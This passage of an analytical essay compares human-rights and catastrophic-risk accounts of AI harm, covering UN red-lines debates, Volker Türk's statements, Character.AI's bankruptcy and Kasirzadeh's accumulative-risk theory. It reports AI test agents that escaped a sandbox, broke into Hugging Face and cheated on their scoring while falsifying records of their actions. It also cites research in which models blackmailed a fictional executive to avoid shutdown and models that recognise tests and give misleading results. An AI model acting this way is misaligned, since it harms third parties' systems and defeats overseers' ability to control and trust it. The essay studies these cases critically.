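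In a United Nations (2026) press release, Bengio said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Ressa, though best known for her work on disinformation, also spoke of risks to "our species". Neither the release nor the findings contain a proposal for what to ban, because the General Assembly told the panel not to prescribe policy. The panel's first full assessment is due in 2027.

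The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador chaired in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador, told Kawamori that the leading developers were concentrated in two countries and that developing countries feared they might never catch up (*Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026).

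Guterres used the term "red lines" in his opening speech, which the UN published as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. He meant that AI must not strip people of dignity or entrench discrimination, and that humans must make the important decisions in courts, hospitals and policing and be accountable for them. He discussed frontier models separately, under "safety", and asked for common baselines and ways to verify risks. He also acknowledged that limiting the dialogue to civilian AI was a weakness, since the same models and chips were already on the battlefield. He repeated his call for a ban on killer robots.

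Some human rights groups were by then using the language of catastrophic risk. IHRB's *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* described AI's risks to individuals, institutions and societies as systemic, cross-border and potentially irreversible. IHRB also asked what leverage governments would have if a major AI company refused to take part, a question that matters under either description of AI harm.

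The day after the dialogue, the Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies and human rights groups, held a meeting on how to follow it up. Participants discussed start-ups that depend on a large company's model and lack the means for human rights due diligence. Such a start-up can ask who its own product may harm, but it often can't inspect the underlying model. The second dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

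### Bans on uses and bans on behaviour

Human rights groups demanded red lines long before Guterres did. In January 2021, European Digital Rights (a network of campaign groups) and about 60 other organisations asked the European Commission to include red lines in its planned AI law. They wanted limits on how police forces, border guards and welfare offices could use AI, starting with biometric mass surveillance, which tracks people in public by their faces or other bodily features.

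The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Ressa announced at the General Assembly in September 2025, began from a different worry. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* quotes its warning that meaningful human control of AI will become "increasingly difficult" in the coming years. The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. According to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, the dangers they named included engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment, the manipulation of children and "systematic human rights violations".

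The signatories left it to governments to choose the red lines, but the campaign's website offered examples, some of which CoinGeek reproduced.

| Possible red line | Rights groups' letter, 2021 | Global Call's examples, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance | Yes, if biometric | Yes |
| Social scoring | Yes | Yes |
| Predictive policing | Yes | No |
| AI in migration control | Yes | No |
| Killing without human control | No, a separate campaign | Yes |
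| AI command of nuclear weapons | No | Yes |
| Uncontrolled release of agents that can attack infrastructure | No | Yes |
| Systems that copy themselves or that nobody can switch off | No | Yes |

Both lists include mass surveillance and social scoring. A universal rule is well suited to both practices, and both would help a dictator stay in power, which worries longtermists too. Predictive policing and migration control appear only on the rights groups' list. They mostly affect people with little political influence, and it would be hard to present them as threats to humanity.

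There was more overlap among the signatories than between the lists. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reported that more than 200 prominent people signed, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. One signatory was Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. More than 70 organisations supported the call, many of them dedicated to AI safety. CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups, published a sympathetic interview in CIVICUS Lens, *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*.

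A ban on a use of AI is enforced differently from a ban on a behaviour. If a law bars a city from using face recognition in public, a resident who finds the cameras can complain, and a court knows whom to hold responsible. A rule against systems that nobody can switch off requires somebody to test each system, ideally before its release. The scientific panel reports that leading models are getting better at recognising tests and giving misleading results. A company could therefore break such a rule without knowing it, and an inspector could miss the breach.

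*UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (The Next Web, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act bans only uses, not AI capabilities. The Global Call was meant to build on company policies that already set limits on dangerous capabilities. Those policies are a useful start, but each company can rewrite its own.

By September 2026, less than four months before the deadline, there was still no international agreement on red lines. On 24 September, three of the groups campaigning for them, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which makes this narrower request, still mentions systematic human rights violations among the crises to prevent, but limiting self-improvement would do little for people already under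 police surveillance.

### Volker Türk's change of emphasis

Volker Türk, High Commissioner since 2022, at first spoke about AI much as his predecessor had. At a business and human rights forum in November 2025, he warned that human rights can be "the first casualty" when powerful technology companies introduce products such as generative AI (UN News' *AI misuse and corporate influence present ‘clear and present’ challenge*).

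At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, Sharma (2026) asked him about the biggest human rights risks from AI (*AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards*). He named inequity first, then bias and discrimination. He said that AI systems will be biased if only men develop them or if the data come from only one part of the world. He also described technology as a means of exercising power, and noted that some companies have larger budgets than small countries.

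He also compared developers who know little about ethics to the creator of Frankenstein's monster, saying, "you develop something that you don't control anymore." His example was hate speech that people spread against the Rohingya on social media in Myanmar, not a machine escaping its makers' control, although the quotation sounds like a warning about that out of context. He proposed a conventional remedy, that companies should carry out human rights impact assessments when they design, launch and market a product, as drug makers test a medicine before selling it.

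His office took the same position in a report of 18 June. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* describes the report as a study of states' obligations throughout the life of an AI system, focused on human rights due diligence.

Türk went much further on 7 September, when he opened the Human Rights Council's 63rd session with a speech, *HRC63* (2026). He said he shared industry insiders' worry that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity", and he called for "cast iron guarantees" of safety before it was too late. At a minimum, he said, the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains should agree on red lines, and there should be independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry.

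He gave two examples of AI that was "too powerful": systems that escape their testing environment and systems that blackmail developers to avoid being turned off. The Next Web reported that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but the speech transcript mentions no AI company. Katanich's *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* suggested that he was partly referring to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. Gizmodo also pointed to a similar disclosure by Anthropic that month, and traced the blackmail example to research Anthropic published in 2025.

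The escapes are better evidence than the blackmail research because they affected real companies' computers. In the blackmail research, models worked for an invented firm and some of them threatened a fictional executive, so nobody was in danger. Blackmail would also be a very broad red line, because models from several developers behaved this way in the tests. If the red line were escape, regulators would learn that a system was too powerful only after it had escaped.

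Türk did not say what the red lines should be. After asking for them, he said that people "also need to consider" AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment. Elsewhere he condemned reported killings by fully autonomous Russian drones and the growing use of digital surveillance for repression, without connecting either to existential risk. The speech thus presented the two accounts of AI harm side by side. The UN's edited version, UNOG Newsroom's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Global Update*, kept the call for red lines but left out the sentence about existential risk, and the speech still made sense without it.

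The sentence was nevertheless striking from a human rights chief, because campaigners such as Access Now had argued that talk of extinction helps the industry avoid strong regulation. Türk used the insiders' warning to demand regulation. He had already complained that delay benefits only the big technology companies and that "a handful of men" had almost unlimited power over AI.

### The letter of 14 September

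A week after promising to write to AI companies, Türk published an open letter to governments as well as developers. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports that he called companies' voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient", either for the harm AI was already doing or for autonomous models that might get around human safeguards. He wrote that countries hosting frontier developers should require them to report serious incidents and carry out human rights due diligence, and should verify what their models can do.

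In the letter, Türk came much closer to combining the two accounts of AI harm. He said the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security were under threat, and argued that people should judge AI's risks mainly by their effect on human rights. He said the few states with leading AI companies had a "particular obligation" to make those companies act responsibly. A human rights lawyer would recognise this as a positive obligation with a duty holder, which Türk had now applied to the dangers that catastrophic risk researchers describe. He also said AI safety should protect future generations.

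Türk wrote of "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives", using "existential" far more loosely than Bostrom. His phrase could include the loss of a person's privacy or job, which would not threaten humanity's future. If the word covers every serious harm, it no longer helps a government decide which to deal with first. Türk also relied on due diligence, in which a company identifies whom its product may hurt, but he didn't explain how a company should assess a small chance that its model hurts everyone.

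In Türk's argument, the people held responsible in the rights-based account must therefore also prevent a new danger, taken from the catastrophic-risk account. This connection is real and has some support in international law, since the UN Human Rights Committee already expects states to protect life against reasonably foreseeable threats from companies. Türk did not say how to divide money and staff between the two kinds of harm, which is the hardest part.

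### How companies, campaigners and governments responded

Two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing outside evaluation of models and more coordination among companies and governments so that safeguards could keep up. His rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported him, according to an AFP story in the Deccan Chronicle, and leaders at Google agreed. Türk welcomed the proposal but insisted that governments also had to regulate. The outside evaluation Amodei proposed resembles the independent verification Türk had asked for, which The Next Web called the demand the industry had most consistently resisted. It was unclear whether the companies would accept an evaluator who could stop a release.

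On the day of Türk's letter, Fight for the Future, a digital rights group known for campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare, responded to the company leaders. Its director, Evan Greer, wrote in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that the industry's technology was dangerous and that the industry could not regulate itself. She wanted strict rules that would hold companies accountable for harm already done and prevent future harm. She did not dismiss catastrophe as science fiction, though she distrusted the company leaders who were warning of it.

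More than 60 organisations and experts went further than Türk and called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. They included members of IFEX, a network of free-expression groups. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) announced in October that the Nigerian group had joined the call. In 2021 Michelle Bachelet had wanted moratoriums on high-risk AI systems and on biometric recognition in public. Five years later, groups that defend journalists were asking for a moratorium on the most capable models, as the Future of Life Institute had before them.

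The institute was cautious about what diplomats could achieve. National leaders spoke about superintelligence at the General Assembly in late September. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions.

Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) describes countries competing to shape global rules as several AI initiatives reached the Human Rights Council. The Council cannot bind any of these countries, and Türk has little influence over the one that matters most, the United States. It told the Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI, and in July 2026 it opposed his second term, as did Russia, according to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*.

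By November, Türk was again warning, in Euronews' *AI being run in a 'medieval' way, says UN rights chief* (2026), that AI might sound futuristic but rested on an age-old story about power. He had made much the same complaint in Delhi nine months earlier, before he began speaking about existential risk.

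## Two recent incidents and what each account leaves out

Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 after families had blamed it for the deaths of their children. Five weeks later, California sued OpenAI because its AI agents had broken into another company's computers. A human rights lawyer would find the second case much harder to handle than the first, but a catastrophic risk researcher would learn more from it.

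### The deaths of young Character.AI users

Several families sued Character.AI, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using it, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In the best-known case, Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Florida in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that the company's chatbots had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship, and that it had offered them to children without proper safeguards. The company argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected what its chatbots wrote. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbots' output as protected speech.

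The company later settled with the family through mediation, according to News Radio 96.7's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026). As a result, no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the boy's death.

A rights analysis of such a case starts with the child's right to life. In its 2018 comment on that right, the UN Human Rights Committee asks states to take adequate measures to prevent suicides, especially among vulnerable people. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child also requires states to protect children's development, although the United States has never ratified it. Under the Guiding Principles, the company should have studied how its chatbots might harm children before letting children use them, and it should help repair any harm it caused.

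Ordinary American law on negligence and defective products let the families claim compensation directly from the company without relying on human rights law. The Guiding Principles alone would not have let them do this. But a judge would ask much the same questions as a human rights lawyer, including who suffered the harm, who should have prevented it and what would put it right.

Bankruptcy makes the last of these harder. In the United States it halts most lawsuits against a company, and people with unpaid claims usually have to share what is left with other creditors. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, mentions serious revenue problems as well as the lawsuits, so there may be little to share.

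The company also held records of what its users, many of them children, had told its chatbots. On 14 October a group of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale would have to address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They reserved the right to object but had not yet done so. Their concerns included child safety, chatbots that posed as doctors and the handling of users' chats.

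A test based on mass harm, such as the one in California's law, would miss all of this because it requires many victims in a single incident, and these children died separately. The attorneys general put the service's monthly users at more than 20 million. If a flaw led one in a million of them to suicide each year, 60 people would die in three years without any incident coming near California's threshold.

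Expected-value reasoning counts such deaths regardless of when or where they happen, but it gives a researcher with limited time little reason to start with them. The researcher might still take an interest in the cause, because if companies cannot reliably stop a chatbot from harming people, that is a reason to doubt that they can control much more capable systems. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that by November 2026 at least eight states were suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harmed children, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

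### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards deliberately turned off. Agents that should have stayed in a closed test environment reached the internet and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) called this an "unprecedented cyber incident".

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face stopped it, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July and went public two days later.

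OpenAI then let in three outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored so that they could cheat, rather than looking for the answers, as OpenAI had first thought. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove confidential information from their account. They took no payment, however, and wrote that, apart from the cuts they marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

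For a catastrophic risk researcher, the incident is a warning because the way it happened resembled the danger Bostrom and Russell had described, of a machine that does harm in pursuit of a harmless aim. Here the aim was a good test score. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and they went ahead anyway. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and succeeded on a small scale. A more capable group of agents that set out to deceive its human supervisors might be much harder to find.

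The incident is good evidence that this kind of failure can begin, but much weaker evidence that it would end in catastrophe. OpenAI had turned off safeguards it uses in its products. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer. They left many traces and lost their access once Hugging Face responded.

A rights lawyer would find very few people harmed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. The company later said the agents had reached five customer datasets. If one of these contained personal information, the people it described might have a privacy claim, but nobody is known to have been hurt.

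Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was behind it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, then said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A public-interest law group later sued OpenAI over the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

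Other incidents show that whether a rights lawyer has a client depends on which computers AI agents happen to reach. In November the child safety group Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and two other organisations sued five leading developers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents also got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. A patient whose records an agent had read would have a familiar privacy claim, as would someone the police investigated because of a false report. Whether anyone has such a claim is therefore a poor guide to how badly the developer lost control.

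### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, accusing the company of endangering the public and misleading people about safety. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state also alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, then admitted to investigators that there had been more than 80 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

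Bonta could bring the case without an injured person. Besides unfair business practices, he accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, which California law treats as an interference with rights that a community shares. States have long used such claims against polluters. The claim suits the incident because the attorney general can act for the public before anyone has died, and a judge can order the company to remove the danger. It gives people who fear loss of control a legal starting point, just as the right to private life gave one to the Dutch groups in the SyRI case.

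The court had not ruled on the argument by early December, and the argument may fail. In 2017 a California appeal court accepted a public nuisance claim against paint companies over lead in homes, but Oklahoma's supreme court rejected one against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. According to Boone, OpenAI has replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. That may be true, but it does not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

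The fines could be small. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both entities, the total would be $400,000. It would be far higher if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI had misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fines in either case.

### The gaps in each account

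The two incidents show some of the things each account handles badly. Earlier cases supply the others.

| Account | Weak on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rights-based | Harm with no claimant yet | A model that could help make a pathogen but has hurt nobody |
| Rights-based | Probability | Comparing certain underpayments with a small chance of disaster |
| Rights-based | Technical causes | Why OpenAI's agents tried to cheat |
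| Catastrophic-risk | Remedy | Compensation for a bereaved family |
| Catastrophic-risk | Consent | A dangerous test that outsiders never agreed to |
| Catastrophic-risk | State abuse of AI | Police surveillance of a government's critics |
| Catastrophic-risk | Discrimination | A model that treats migrants' benefit claims as suspicious |

Human rights law can impose duties before anyone is hurt, as the rubbish tip case in Istanbul showed. But a court usually gives a yes-or-no ruling on whether a state violated a right, which does little to help a regulator choose between a 1% risk and a 10% risk when it can address only one.

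Finding the responsible company also doesn't explain what went wrong inside its models. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI had accidentally given an impossible task to most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat. A human rights impact assessment would list the people a test might harm, but it would be unlikely to uncover that mistake, so someone also has to study the agents to know what to change.

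The investigators' work also shows the limits of the catastrophic-risk account. They explained what the agents did and why, which should help prevent another attack, but they had no power to compensate anyone. The account does not cover what a developer owes to people it has already harmed.

Consent is a less obvious omission. Neither Hugging Face nor the owners of the five datasets agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) similarly argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". An expected-value calculation may favour a test that is likely to improve security and has a tiny chance of causing a disaster, but it leaves out whether the people exposed to that risk accepted it.

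Catastrophic risk researchers often look to governments to supervise companies, so they can overlook how governments use AI themselves. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Longtermists worry that AI could make a dictatorship permanent, but a police force that watches journalists for five years and then stops falls well short of that. Governments created a similar gap in the rights-based account by allowing themselves to exclude national security from the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

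Discrimination can affect millions of people and still look minor beside extinction. A biased lending model that refuses more loans becomes an existential risk only if harms of this kind can add up to something worse.

### How small harms might add up to a catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that smaller AI harms can add up to an existential catastrophe. She calls the usual picture, in which a superintelligent machine abruptly destroys or permanently cripples humanity, decisive existential risk. In what she calls accumulative existential risk, many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, where each emission is tiny but the total is dangerous.

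She divides the process into four steps:

1. AI causes limited damage in several places, such as a faulty trading decision or a false story that many people believe.
2. The damage spreads through systems that depend on one another, including markets, governments and armies.
3. The effects reinforce each other. For example, a government steps up surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance.
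4. Society becomes so fragile that a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust official information, which makes order harder to restore, and governments busy with their own crises fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

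In this story, rights violations help cause the catastrophe. That answers the main complaint on each side, since regulators also protect civilisation when they protect privacy, and surveillance becomes relevant to researchers who study extinction. Loi and colleagues suspected longtermists of neglecting a similar path, through failing institutions.

The evidence is stronger for the separate steps than for the whole chain. Kasirzadeh cites research on how one power station's failure can spread through an electricity grid, and on people in Uganda and Zimbabwe who censored themselves because of surveillance. But nobody has seen AI harms pass through all four steps, and the 2040 story is a thought experiment. She wants researchers to test the idea with computer simulations.

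Small changes in the assumptions greatly change the estimated chance of collapse. Limited damage from AI is already happening, so three steps remain. If each had a one in two chance of following from the one before, the chance of collapse would be one in eight, but with a one in ten chance at each step, it would be one in a thousand. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route less plausible than the decisive one. That is fair, but mostly because so little is known about either.

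She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic supports her claim that trouble spreads quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that collapse would be permanent, because economies recovered, partly thanks to vaccines that scientists in different countries developed together.

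Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage, because it reflects how societies work and would lead regulators to watch for early signs of trouble. She proposes that separate bodies monitor different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do, while a central authority supervises the most advanced AI. Such a system could record both the deaths of Character.AI's users and the break-in at Hugging Face, which different officials might otherwise treat as unrelated. But she leaves open how to tell when accumulated harm has become critical. Without a test for that, regulators could interpret almost any bad news as a sign of approaching collapse.

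Her account also doesn't fully cover what human rights lawyers care about. It gives a reason to prevent violations that weaken society, but some violations don't weaken it. A government might use AI to persecute a small, unpopular minority for decades and become more stable as a result. The accumulative account could rank that persecution below a series of market crashes, though its victims would have a far stronger claim to a remedy than the investors.
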